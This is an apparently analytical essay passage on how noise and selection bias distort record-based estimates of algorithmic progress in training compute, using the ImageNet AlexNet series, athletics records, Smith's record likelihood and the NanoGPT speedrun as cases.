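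MIRI's published slopes, with and without individual models, imply that the second record needed about 250 times less compute than the first, GPT-4, and that the third needed only about 10% less than the second. A fit to the whole staircase up to 29 September 2025 gives a roughly fivefold fall per year instead of 70-fold, and a halving time of 5.3 months instead of 2.0. GPT-4 is also a poor starting point here, because it scored 21.5 and the dataset lacks weaker models from before 2023. MIRI gave this level a low weight in its average, so the headline result depends much less on it than on other levels.

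Choosing a later end date solves the problem only if someone looked for new records up to that date. It is hard to tell whether anyone did so for AlexNet-level accuracy. Submissions to OpenAI's public tracker had to include the calculations and use only ImageNet photographs for training. The lack of entries after EfficientNet is weak evidence that the record stood, because the designers of a new model had little reason to measure how quickly it passed a score from 2012.

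*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* covers ImageNet models up to 2022, but it can't extend the AlexNet series. It estimates compute for complete training runs, not for the part needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. It also leaves out re-implementations, which make up most of the series, and models found by automated architecture search, such as EfficientNet. Its statistical model implies a halving time of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level. (Top-1 accuracy counts only a classifier's first guess.) But the statistical model assumes a constant rate of progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace changed. Their estimate therefore can't show whether the compute needed to match AlexNet kept falling after May 2019.

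## How noise makes a compute record too low

If Hernandez and Brown had trained the same network twice, one run might have reached AlexNet's accuracy after seven epochs and the other after nine. Either figure would be a fair measurement, but a record series keeps only the lowest. Lucky measurements are therefore more likely to become records, and the record tends to be lower than the compute the best method really needs. If this selection bias grows over time, it makes the halving time look too short.

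On the base-2 logarithmic scale, the measured compute of model i is

yᵢ = mᵢ + eᵢ

where mᵢ is the value that careful repeated measurement would give and eᵢ is the noise in this particular measurement, in halvings.

### The lowest of several equal models

Suppose that several models need the same compute and that the measurements have normally distributed noise but are each right on average. The lowest measurement will then be too low on average. With two models, the measurements differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations of the noise, so the lower one is on average half that, 0.56 standard deviations, below the true value. The average error grows with the number of models.

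| Equally good models | Record too low by (standard deviations) | Too low by, if the noise is half a halving | Too low by, if the noise is one halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7× | 2.9× |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.8× | 3.4× |

If these models appear one after another, the first measurement is right on average, but the running minimum then drifts downwards, so the graph appears to show progress even though every model is equally good.

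The number of records in such a series doesn't depend on the size or shape of the noise. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the standard argument. Without progress, the newest of n models is as likely as any other to have the lowest measurement, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n. The expected number of records among n models is therefore

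1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Sixteen equally good models in random order would set 3.4 records on average, and six or more about 6% of the time. The ImageNet series of sixteen models has six records, so the number of records alone is only weak evidence that the compute requirement fell.

The size of the fall is much better evidence that the fall is real. Noise alone could take the record 5.5 halvings below AlexNet only if its standard deviation were about three halvings, a typical error of more than eightfold. Nothing in the measurements suggests errors that large, so most of the fall is real, though noise could still have changed the estimated rate.

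Noise can also create records that a perfect measurement would not show. In *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013) simulated random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus a random jump. The more noise they added to each new position before comparing it with the earlier ones, the more records they counted. They counted fewer when a new position had to beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin.

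Requiring each new record to beat the previous one by a set margin would remove the weakest record, ShuffleNet v2, from the ImageNet series. It used only 16% less compute than ShuffleNet v1, a difference that ordinary noise could explain. Removing it barely changes the halving time, and a margin would not eliminate the bias, because the measurements that meet it are still the lowest ones.

### A test on athletics records

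Athletics allows a direct test of how far records improve by chance, because the same events take place every year. In *Evolution of Athletic Records*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007) studied 22 men's disciplines at the German championships. For each discipline, they calculated the average and standard deviation of the annual best results from 1973 to 1984. They then predicted the best result of the next twelve years, assuming that nobody had improved.

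If results are normally distributed, the best of twelve years should be 1.63 standard deviations better than the average. In the 100 metres, the annual bests averaged 10.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives a predicted best of 10.15, and the actual best was 10.16. The annual bests averaged 10.35 seconds in the second period too, so one good year was enough to produce a time almost 0.2 seconds faster than usual.

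The best result fell clearly outside the prediction in only four of the 22 disciplines: the discus, the 110-metre hurdles and the two walking events. All four results were better than predicted. In the hurdles, the prediction was 13.58 seconds and the best time was 13.05.

Some of the other 18 disciplines still improved, since a separate test on the averages found a clear improvement in ten of the 22. In the pole vault, for instance, the average annual best rose from 5.36 to 5.55 metres, but the best result of the second period, 5.70 metres, was still within the range that chance alone could produce. Records can therefore miss real progress as well as suggest progress that didn't happen.

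Gembris and colleagues also predicted the world's best performances of the 1990s from those of the 1980s, but the results in 11 of 19 disciplines fell outside the prediction. Nine were better, and the discus and hammer were worse. The fastest 5,000 metres took about 12 minutes 39 seconds, 17 seconds less than expected by chance. So the method that explains most of the German records by chance also detects large improvements where they occurred.

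### The bias when models improve

The compute needed to match AlexNet clearly fell, so a model of the bias has to include progress. In the 1980s, Ballerini and Resnick modelled sports records using noisy measurements around a steady trend. Franke and colleagues study the same model, which has an exact solution if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in the study of extreme values. Here the longer tail is on the low-compute side, so measurements far below the trend are more common than measurements far above it. The standard deviation is 1.28 times the distribution's scale, s.

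Suppose each new model truly needs c·s halvings less compute than the one before. Compared with the newest of N models, the previous one needs c·s more, the one before that 2c·s more, and so on. The record lies no more than x·s below the newest model's true level only if this holds for every one of the N measurements. Multiplying their probabilities gives

exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−(x+c))) · … · exp(−e^(−(x+(N−1)c))) = exp(−S·e^(−x))

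where

S = 1 + e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−(N−1)c) = (1 − e^(−cN)) / (1 − e^(−c))

Because S·e^(−x) equals e^(−(x − ln S)), the result is the original Gumbel curve moved by ln S. The record is therefore lower, on average, than a single measurement of the newest model by

bias = s · ln[(1 − e^(−cN)) / (1 − e^(−c))]

S can be read as the number of models that could still plausibly hold the record. The newest model counts as one, and an older model counts for less the further it has fallen behind. A model s halvings behind counts as 0.37, and one 3s halvings behind counts as 0.05.

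With a single model, S is 1 and the bias is zero. Without progress, old models stay as competitive as new ones, so S equals N and the bias keeps growing as s·ln N. With steady progress, old models stop being competitive about as fast as new ones arrive, and the bias levels off at −s·ln(1 − e^(−c)). S reaches 95% of its final value once total progress is about three times s.

Only the part of the bias that grows over time affects the halving time. It makes later records too low by more than early ones, which steepens the fitted line. Ordinary least squares does not correct for this, but other methods, such as the statistician Richard Smith's likelihood for records, build the selection into the fit.

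The bias also depends on how often records occur. The newest model has a 1/S chance of setting a record, and the bias equals s times the natural logarithm of one over that chance. If one new model in four sets a record, the bias is 1.4 times s. With Gumbel noise, the expected level of the running minimum is the same whether or not the newest model set a record, so the formula applies to a line through the records as well as to one through the whole staircase.

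### The size of the bias in the ImageNet series

The ImageNet record fell by 5.46 halvings over sixteen models, or 0.36 halvings per model. At that pace, the formula gives a final bias of 0.33 halvings for s = 0.5 (a typical error of about 1.6-fold) and 1.2 halvings for s = 1 (a typical error of about 2.4-fold).

But the measured fall includes the bias, so true progress must have been slower than 0.36 halvings per model. Solving for the true rate and the bias together gives a final bias of 0.35 halvings for s = 0.5 and 1.43 for s = 1. The true gain would then be 35-fold or 16-fold, respectively, instead of 44-fold. The next table shows how the bias builds up.

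| Record | Place among the 16 models | Bias if s = 0.5 (halvings) | Bias if s = 1 (halvings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 3 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 12 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 14 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 16 | 0.35 | 1.43 |

Most of the bias is already present at GoogLeNet. AlexNet is the only unbiased record, since it belongs to the series regardless of its compute, and it also has the highest leverage. Adding the bias back to each record and refitting the line raises the halving time from 15.8 months to 16.8 for s = 0.5 and to 21.8 for s = 1. The effect is small if typical errors are around 1.6-fold, but larger than almost any other error in the series if they are around 2.4-fold.

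The Gumbel curve probably overstates how far noise lowers the record. Its long tail produces more very lucky measurements than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. For sixteen equal models, the record is 2.2 standard deviations too low with Gumbel noise and 1.8 with normal noise.

### More models every year

The levelling-off depends on constant progress from one model to the next. If the number of models released each year keeps rising while the field improves at the same yearly rate, each model improves less on the one before it. More models then have a realistic chance of setting the record at any time, so the bias keeps growing.

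Let g be the yearly progress in halvings and r the number of models per year, so that c = g/(r·s). When c is small, the bias levels off near s·ln(r·s/g), and doubling the number of models per year adds about 0.69·s to the bias. If the number doubles at regular intervals, the bias grows by the same amount in each interval. The record then falls too fast but still follows a straight line, so the error would not be visible in the graph.

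For example, suppose s is 0.5 and the number of models doubles every two years. The bias then grows by 0.17 halvings a year. If a record series fell by 0.76 halvings a year, as the ImageNet series does, true progress would be 0.59 halvings a year, a halving time of 20 months instead of 16.

Records can even keep being set without any progress if the number of competitors grows. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes a 1975 result by Yang, who was trying to explain the frequency of sports records. If the number of competitors grows exponentially, the chance of a new record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. When the number doubles every year, about half of all competitors to date belong to the current year, so a new record is set in about half of all years.

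When the noise is normal, extra competitors matter less because very lucky results are rarer. Gembris and colleagues compare adding competitors to compressing the time axis, so that more attempts fit into each year. They expected German reunification to have little effect on the best results, even though it raised the population from about 60 million to 80 million.

The ImageNet series has too few models for this to matter much, and the number per year did not keep rising. Only measured models count, because a model must be measured to set a record by luck. The problem is more serious for large collections of language models, where the number of entries can rise from year to year.

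### Real differences between models

So far, noise has meant measurement error. Models also differ in how much compute they really need, but those differences do not bias the record as a measure of the best method. If one of ten designs truly needs half as much compute as the others, the record should be that lower figure.

Human height shows the difference between real variation and measurement error. Gembris and colleagues list the tallest person in several countries, including one of 2.31 metres in the United States and one of 2.20 metres in Denmark, whose population was about a fiftieth as large. The tallest person in a larger population is taller, and the extra height is real. If everyone were the same height and the tape measure were unreliable, a larger population would still produce a higher record, but the whole difference would be measurement error.

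In the same way, the best network will improve as developers try more designs, even if the average design doesn't. The compute saving is real, and other developers can get it by copying the best design. But compute requirements may not keep falling at the same rate if the number of attempts stops growing.

Much of the scatter in the ImageNet data is clearly real. VGG-11 and GoogLeNet appeared in the same month, and VGG-11 needed six times as much compute. The spread of all sixteen measurements is therefore a poor guide to the size of the noise, and so is the number of records. With the progress rates calculated above, the trend model predicts 8.7 records for s = 0.5 and 5.5 for s = 1. The actual number, six, is closer to the prediction for s = 1, but a model can miss the record simply because its design needs more compute, even if noise did not raise its measurement.

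Real differences also reduce the bias, because a clearly worse model is not a serious rival. The derivation still works if the models don't improve in equal steps:

bias = s · ln Σ e^(−Δᵢ/s)

Here Δᵢ is the true gap in required compute, in halvings, between model i and the best model. The measured gaps between EfficientNet and the other fifteen models give a bias of 0.17 halvings for s = 0.5 and 0.9 for s = 1, about half to two thirds of the earlier estimates. These figures are probably a little too low, since a lucky measurement of EfficientNet would make the gaps look larger than they are.

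### Where the noise comes from

The largest known source of noise is the learning-rate schedule. Before Hernandez and Brown smoothed it, many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Smoothing reduced compute two- to fourfold, or by one to two halvings, which fits the final epoch counts. ResNet-18 needed 15 epochs, a 2.1-fold reduction from 31, and ResNet-50 needed 8, a 3.9-fold reduction.

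Nearly every model in their comparison used the smoother schedule, so it was not a source of noise there. But its effect shows how much a choice unrelated to a model's design can change the result. An analyst who took compute figures from papers with different schedules could easily introduce errors of one or two halvings. Some noise may also remain in the retrained series, because one schedule can suit some networks better than others.

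The quality of the code matters too. Their MobileNet v2 reached a final top-1 accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 71.9% for PyTorch's version. Their ShuffleNet v1 reached 64.6%, compared with 67.6% in the original paper. It is unclear how much compute these differences in final accuracy represent at the lower target. But MobileNet v2 missed the record by a factor of only 1.6, so a better training run might have changed the series.

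Accuracy also fluctuates from one epoch to the next. A model counts as having reached the target the first time its measured accuracy is high enough, even if it falls back an epoch later. This is also selection, but within a single training run, and it always makes compute look too low. The error is larger where the learning curve is flatter. AlexNet gained its last 0.3 percentage points over 28 epochs, so a fluctuation of 0.1 points could change its result by about nine epochs, or 10% of its compute. SqueezeNet, whose final accuracy was only 80.6%, also passed the target on a flat part of its curve. A 0.1-point fluctuation would matter much less for GoogLeNet, which ended at 88.0%.

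Rounding up to whole epochs, which matters most for EfficientNet's short run, pushes measured compute the other way.

Another source of noise is the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the photographs. Two runs that differ only in their seed will not reach the target at exactly the same point in training. Hernandez and Brown reported no repeat runs, so we can't tell from their data how large this effect is. Training each record-setting model a few more times would show how large it is, and the new runs would be free of selection bias because nobody would have picked them for their low compute.

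The six records lie within 0.4 halvings of their fitted line, which suggests that the noise is closer to s = 0.5 than to s = 1. This is only a rough guide, because a running minimum is always smoother than the measurements behind it.

### Estimates of undisclosed compute

For recent language models, the compute figure is often an outsider's estimate, because developers rarely publish the real one. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models available. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some used far less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,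 2026).

Willison (2025) records an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told an author after publication that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model.

Only errors that differ between models affect the halving time. A model is more likely to become a record if outsiders underestimate its compute. If they overestimate its compute, even the most efficient model of its time may never appear in the series.

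The overestimates may also be related to training efficiency. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, an outsider who assumes that a very capable model used as much compute as its rivals will miss the saving that the analysis is meant to measure. This error makes algorithmic progress look too slow, which is the opposite of the bias from selection.

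### Models that nobody tuned for the old target

The ImageNet series also has an error in the opposite direction. Measured compute is too high for the later networks, because nobody tuned them to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little compute as possible.

This is partly because a network built for high accuracy is often larger than a low target requires. When Hernandez and Brown made ResNet-50 shallower and narrower and gave it smaller images, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. That would have cut its compute to about 56 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly below GoogLeNet's 61 × 10¹⁵. So a smaller ResNet could have set a record in December 2015, in the middle of the 31 months without one. Adding it to the fit changes the halving time only from 15.8 to 15.6 months, because its date is close to the average date.

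The later records leave less room for this kind of saving. Hernandez and Brown also tried larger and smaller versions of ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, and the original sizes already seemed close to right for the target. Better learning rates and schedules might still have reduced the compute. If such tuning had halved the compute of all five records after AlexNet, the halving time would be 13.6 months.

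A twofold saving from tuning would therefore shorten the estimated halving time by about two months, while correcting for selection bias would lengthen it by one month if s = 0.5 and by six months if s = 1. The two errors may partly cancel, but no measurements show which is larger. Repeat runs would reduce the selection bias but would not fix poor tuning.

### Faster progress among record holders

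A more recent analysis allows a comparison between models picked for efficiency and models picked for something else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 language models. They assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

C = k · log F + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the model's algorithmic quality. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained by the same recipe. With k known, b is whatever part of a model's capability its compute doesn't explain.

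Ho and colleagues then measured how fast b rose in two groups of models. Among the most capable models at each date, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year, a halving time of 4.6 months. Among the models with the highest b at each date, which are record holders in algorithmic quality, the compute needed fell about 9-fold a year, a halving time of 3.8 months.

Selection bias would produce a difference in this direction. If outsiders underestimate a model's compute, or if its benchmark scores are high by chance, its b comes out too high. Picking the highest b at each date favours such models more than picking the most capable models does, because errors in the compute estimates affect only the first choice.

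But the evidence is weak. The estimates range from 1- to 50-fold a year for the most capable models and from 3- to 40-fold for the record holders. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, as the results for each family show.

| Family used to estimate k | Yearly reduction, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly reduction, record holders in quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
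| LLaMA 2 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

The difference disappears with the LLaMA 2 value. Where it appears, it could be real rather than an effect of noise. The most capable models often come from developers with a lot of compute, and these models need not be the most efficient. Efficiency may have improved faster among smaller models.

The intervals for the record holders are also narrower, although the underlying data are no better. Ho and colleagues calculated the intervals from how closely the points follow a straight line. Keeping only the best model at each date removes most of the scatter around that line, including the unlucky measurements, so the tight fit is partly a result of the selection.

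## Estimating the trend with the non-records included

A record series has selection bias because it keeps the lucky measurements and drops the rest. An analyst can include the selection in the statistical model, require repeated runs before accepting a record, or fit the trend to every measured model. All three approaches need information that a list of records doesn't contain.

### Smith's likelihood for records

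In a 1988 paper, *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood*, the statistician Richard Smith built selection into the model and applied the method to running times for the mile and the marathon.

A record can improve while the typical annual best does not, as happened in the mile. The world record fell from 3:48.95 in 1979 to 3:46.32 in 1985, and Track & Field News (2025), which lists the fastest mile of each year, shows no better time in the next six years. The annual bests averaged 3:48.3 from 1979 to 1985 and 3:48.7 from 1986 to 1991.

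Someone who has only the list of records doesn't know the best time in each year from 1986 to 1991, but does know that it was slower than 3:46.32. Each of those best times is a censored observation, a value known only to lie on one side of a limit.

Smith's method uses both kinds of information. For a compute series, let m(t) be the trend in log₂ compute, yᵢ the measured value of a record and Rᵢ the record that stood when model i appeared. The likelihood, which is the probability of the whole history under a given trend, is

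L = ∏ f(yᵢ − m(tᵢ)) × ∏ S(Rᵢ − m(tᵢ))

The first product runs over the records, and f is the probability density of the noise. The second runs over the non-records, and S(x) is the probability that the noise exceeds x, so each of its factors is the probability that a model failed to beat the standing record. The analyst finds the trend and the amount of noise that maximize L.

The second product corrects for selection. A trend that runs through the records fits them closely, but under that trend later models should have beaten the records easily, so a long run of failures to do so would be very improbable.

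Smith found that mile times had improved linearly since 1931, while marathon times improved steadily until 1965 and only slightly afterwards. A normal distribution fit the annual bests at least as well as the usual extreme-value distributions. Smith considered the short-term forecasts satisfactory but had serious reservations about predicting long-term limits.

Those reservations were justified. City AM's *Josh Kerr took the mile record* (2026) reports that the mile record fell by 21 seconds in the fifty years to 1976 but by only seven in the next fifty, to 3:42.66. If the earlier pace had continued from 1985, the record would now be around 3:29. The likelihood corrects for selection, but we can't use it to tell whether a trend will continue.

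In the marathon, by contrast, ten of the 27 years from 1988 to 2014 produced a world record, when chance alone would produce about four. A 2014 article in Significance, a statistics magazine, applied Smith's approach to the best times from those years. The fitted trend put the annual best below two hours sometime between 2030 and 2037.

That analysis seems to depart from Smith's method, though. According to a footnote, it censored each non-record year at that year's own best time instead of at the standing record. The fitted line also follows the world records closely. A trend for annual bests should lie below the record speeds, because records come from unusually good years, yet the article criticizes an ordinary straight-line fit for doing so.

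### The likelihood for the ImageNet series

The sixteen ImageNet models contribute these factors:

| Model | Date | Factor in the likelihood (compute in 10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | Density at 266 |
| VGG-11 | September 2014 | Probability of needing more than 266 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | Density at 61.4 |
| Three ResNets, SqueezeNet, Wide ResNet, DenseNet, ResNeXt | December 2015 to November 2016 | Seven probabilities of needing more than 61.4 |
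| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | Density at 24.0 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | Density at 12.9 |
| MobileNet v2 | January 2018 | Probability of needing more than 12.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | June 2018 | Density at 10.8 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | June 2018 | Probability of needing more than 10.8 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | Density at 6.0 |

The line through the six records passes through 38 × 10¹⁵ operations in December 2015. If the average model had needed that little, and the noise had a standard deviation of half a halving (a factor of about 1.4), each ResNet would have had about an 8% chance of failing to beat GoogLeNet. All three failed, and so did the next four models. These seven failures are more likely if the trend is higher, the noise is greater or both, so including them moves the fit in that direction.

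With Gumbel noise of scale s, the logarithm of the likelihood has a simple form:

ln L = −k ln s + Σ uᵢ − Σ e^(uᵢ), where uᵢ = (cᵢ − m(tᵢ))/s

Here k is the number of records, and cᵢ is model i's measured value if it set a record and the standing record if it didn't. The first sum covers only the records, and the second covers all the models. The trend is a straight line, m(t) = a − gt, where g is the number of halvings per year. Franke and colleagues call this steady trend plus noise the linear drift model.

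Maximizing ln L gives a halving time of 12.1 months with Gumbel noise and 14.3 months with normal noise. Both are shorter than the 15.8 months from the line through the records, so they imply faster progress, even though the method corrects for a bias that is supposed to make progress look too fast.

The fitted noise explains this result. Its standard deviation is a little over one halving under either assumption, which is probably larger than the measurement errors in this series. The likelihood has only one term for scatter, so that term covers real differences between designs as well as lucky measurements. The fitted trend therefore describes a typical model, which needed far more compute than the record in the middle of the series. In the Gumbel fit, an average model in June 2012 would have needed nearly four times as much compute as AlexNet. Nobody measured any other model from that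 year, so the data can't confirm this.

Most of these networks' designers were aiming for accuracy rather than low training compute, unlike runners in a mile race, who are all trying to run fast. It is therefore debatable whether Wide ResNet, which used five times as much compute as GoogLeNet, should count as a failed attempt at the efficiency record.

### The missing failures

The method needs the number of failed attempts and their dates, and a single failure can change the result. In the ImageNet estimate, removing VGG-11 changes the Gumbel fit from 12.1 months to 15.0. VGG-11 appeared more than two years after AlexNet and still needed more compute than AlexNet, which is improbable unless the trend was still high in 2014.

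Hernandez and Brown published their non-records, but most failures go unreported. One entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, came after "dozens of failed experiments", according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). An analyst who sees only the successful entry can't include the failed experiments in the likelihood.

Adam and Tawn (2016), in *Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods*, derive a version that doesn't need a list of attempts. It uses the length of the wait between records. With Gumbel noise, a period in which the record stays at R contributes the factor

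exp(−∫ e^((R − m(t))/s) dt)

A longer wait makes this factor smaller unless the trend is well above the record. But the trend now depends on how often people make attempts. Doubling the number of attempts per year lowers m by 0.69·s, exactly as a real improvement of that size would, so we can't distinguish better methods from more frequent attempts using the waiting times alone.

Even with complete dates, a few records contain little information. Adam and Tawn fitted a trend to the women's 1,500 and 3,000 metres records from 1972 to 1992, assuming that times improve quickly at first and then level off. The 1,500-metre series had three records, and its estimated total improvement was 8.9 seconds, with a standard error of 31.1 seconds. The 3,000-metre series had six records, as many as the ImageNet series, and its estimated total improvement was 37.7 seconds, with a standard error of 13.9.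 The amount of noise was even harder to estimate, at 4.1 seconds with a standard error of 7.2.

They called some of the resulting confidence intervals "unacceptably large" and concluded that the trend has to be estimated from other data. For the men's 400-metre freestyle, which had 45 records between 1908 and 2004, they estimated it from the times of Olympic champions. With the trend fixed, they estimated the noise at 5.3 seconds, with a standard error of only 0.8. Histories simulated from this fit had 43 records on average, close to the actual 45.

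Another way to add information is to use all the good results instead of only the records. *Six-Day Footraces in the Post-Pedestrianism Era* (Salvesen, 2019) did this for races in which runners cover as much distance as possible in six days. The men's analysis used all 87 performances of at least 525 miles and divided the probability density of each by the probability of reaching 525 miles. This accounts for the missing weaker results without requiring the number of them. The analysis gave a 53% chance that someone would break the men's record within ten years.

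A compute analyst could do the same with every model that came within, say, a factor of four of the record. Salvesen assumed that the distribution stayed the same from 1981 to 2018, so the analyst would have to add a trend. The cut-off would also affect the result. Salvesen had to try several cut-offs before finding fits that looked sensible, partly because many runners stop at round numbers such as 500 miles.

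These methods usually assume that attempts are independent. The three ResNets share a design and a training recipe, so their failures provide less evidence than three unrelated failures would. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* extends the likelihood to related attempts and tests it on Olympic high jumping, but the calculation then requires simulation. For the ImageNet series, keeping only one model per paper barely changes the Gumbel estimate, which becomes 12.0 months.

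### Repeated runs before a record counts

Selection bias shrinks when each measurement is more accurate. Averaging four training runs that differ only in their random seed halves the noise from the seed. By the Gumbel formula, halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the bias at the end of the ImageNet series from 0.35 halvings to about 0.07. The bias falls by a larger factor than the noise because fewer old models remain close enough to the newest one for noise to make them look better.

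The NanoGPT speedrun requires repeated runs. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's repository, sets the task of using eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Validation loss measures how badly the network predicts text it hasn't trained on. An early 2025 copy of *modded-nanogpt* requires enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

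One standard way to do this is to calculate

t = (3.28 − x̄) / (sd/√n)

from the average loss x̄ and the standard deviation sd of n runs. Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. With five runs, the average has to be about 0.0034 below the target to pass, and with twenty runs about 0.0011 below. Contestants must therefore train slightly longer than the method really needs, so the rule tends to make records a little too slow.

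A method can still pass by luck. If people submitted a hundred methods whose true average loss was just above 3.28, about one would pass. Contestants also choose their settings using the same validation text that the methods are judged on, so the settings may suit that text unusually well, and more runs on it wouldn't detect this.

Repeated runs wouldn't have fixed most of the known problems in the ImageNet series either. They average out the effect of the random seed, but not the effect of poor code or of a learning-rate schedule that suits one network better than another. They are also affordable only for small models, so a developer is unlikely to repeat the largest training runs just to measure their efficiency.

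The speedrun has records from a period when the AlexNet series has none. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the starting time at 45 minutes in early 2024. By late January 2025, the 21st record had brought it down to about three minutes. The time stayed close to that until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. The May 2026 entry that djdumpling describes takes 81.2 seconds.

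That is a 33-fold improvement in a little over two years, or a halving roughly every five months, but most of the improvement came in the first year. From January 2025 to May 2026 the time fell only 2.2-fold, a halving time of about 14 months.

These are halving times for wall-clock time on fixed hardware, not for the number of operations. Some of the improvements, such as 8-bit arithmetic in part of the network and faster communication between the chips, make the hardware do the same operations faster, so they would not lower a compute record. Keller Jordan also used wall-clock time in a 2024 study of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and cut the training time needed to reach 94% accuracy to 3.29 seconds on a single chip. Part of that gain came from training for fewer epochs, which saves operations, but the time alone isn't enough to work out how many.

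Timing also introduces errors. After a rule change, the organizers re-timed the 21st record and got 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. The time differed by 2% with no change in the method, while the May 2026 entry beat the previous record by only 0.7%.

One track of the contest comes closer to measuring compute. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, contestants in this track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the network's weights) and settings such as the learning rate. Since the network and data are fixed, each step takes about the same number of operations, apart from the optimizer's own work. Results must clear a statistical threshold, which stops contestants from winning by picking a lucky random seed. But this track leaves out better network designs, which account for much of the progress in the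 ImageNet series.

Another contest, whose rules appear in *record submissions*, fixes the training time at ten minutes and compares the final loss. A new record must beat the old one by a set margin and show evidence at p < 0.01. This is a stricter test of whether a new method is better, but estimating a halving time from these losses requires a further assumption about how loss falls with compute.

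Contests like these also help make up for the missing data on failed attempts. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, values the speedrun partly because its long public history gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into the progress, which papers that report only a final model rarely do. But the speedrun covers only one small network, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* cautions that it misses improvements that depend on scale and that contestants exploit quirks of the benchmark.

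### A line through all sixteen models

The simplest way to avoid selecting records is to fit the line to every measured model. For the ImageNet series, least squares on all sixteen models gives 0.874 halvings a year, or a halving time of 13.7 months. With one model per paper, the halving time is 14.1 months.

Including the non-records makes the line steeper, even though selection bias already makes the records fall too fast, because the gap between non-records and records narrows over time. The eight non-records from 2014 to 2016 used, on average, 3.8 times the compute given by the line through the records. The two from 2018, MobileNet v2 and the larger ShuffleNet v2, used 1.6 times as much as the line gives.

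If those two had also been 3.8 times above the records line, the halving time would be 15.4 months, almost the same as from the records alone. The narrowing gap therefore explains nearly all of the difference. The gap probably narrowed more because of which networks Hernandez and Brown measured than because the pace of progress changed. Both 2018 non-records belong to families designed for mobile devices, while most of the earlier ones were built for high accuracy.

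The full set of models has its own selection problem at the start of the period. AlexNet is the only model from 2012, and it used 2.6 times less compute (1.4 halvings) than the trend line implies for its date. Without it, the halving time would be 10.9 months. Other networks from 2012 could enter the comparison only if they reached AlexNet's accuracy, and AlexNet was the first to do so. The regression therefore compares the best network of 2012 with a mixture of good and bad ones from later years.

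A line through all the models estimates how fast the average measured model improved, while the records show how fast the least training compute known to reach the target fell. Those rates can differ for a long time. If developers release many large networks that are inefficient at the old target, the average gets worse even though the best method is still available.

### Accuracy, compute, data and year in one model

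Hernandez and Brown could include only networks that they trained or got training curves for. A statistical model can use ordinary published results instead, even if no two networks reach the same accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu did this in 2022 in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using an extended version of a dataset of 124 ImageNet models. They took up to three of the best models from each paper and estimated each model's training compute from its design or from its training time and type of chip.

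Their equation for top-1 accuracy P is

logit(P) = logit(σ(C) · σ(D)) + ε

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, logit is its inverse, and ε is normally distributed noise. C and D stand for effective compute and effective data:

C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year · (year − 2012) + β_data · ln(data)

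Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The estimates of α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783 give AlexNet an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the 63% that Erdil and Besiroglu quote. With the same compute and data in 2019, the equation gives 77%. The whole improvement comes from the two terms for the year, which represent algorithmic progress.

The halving time is how long the year term takes to make up for halving the compute:

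H = ln 2 · α_compute / α_year

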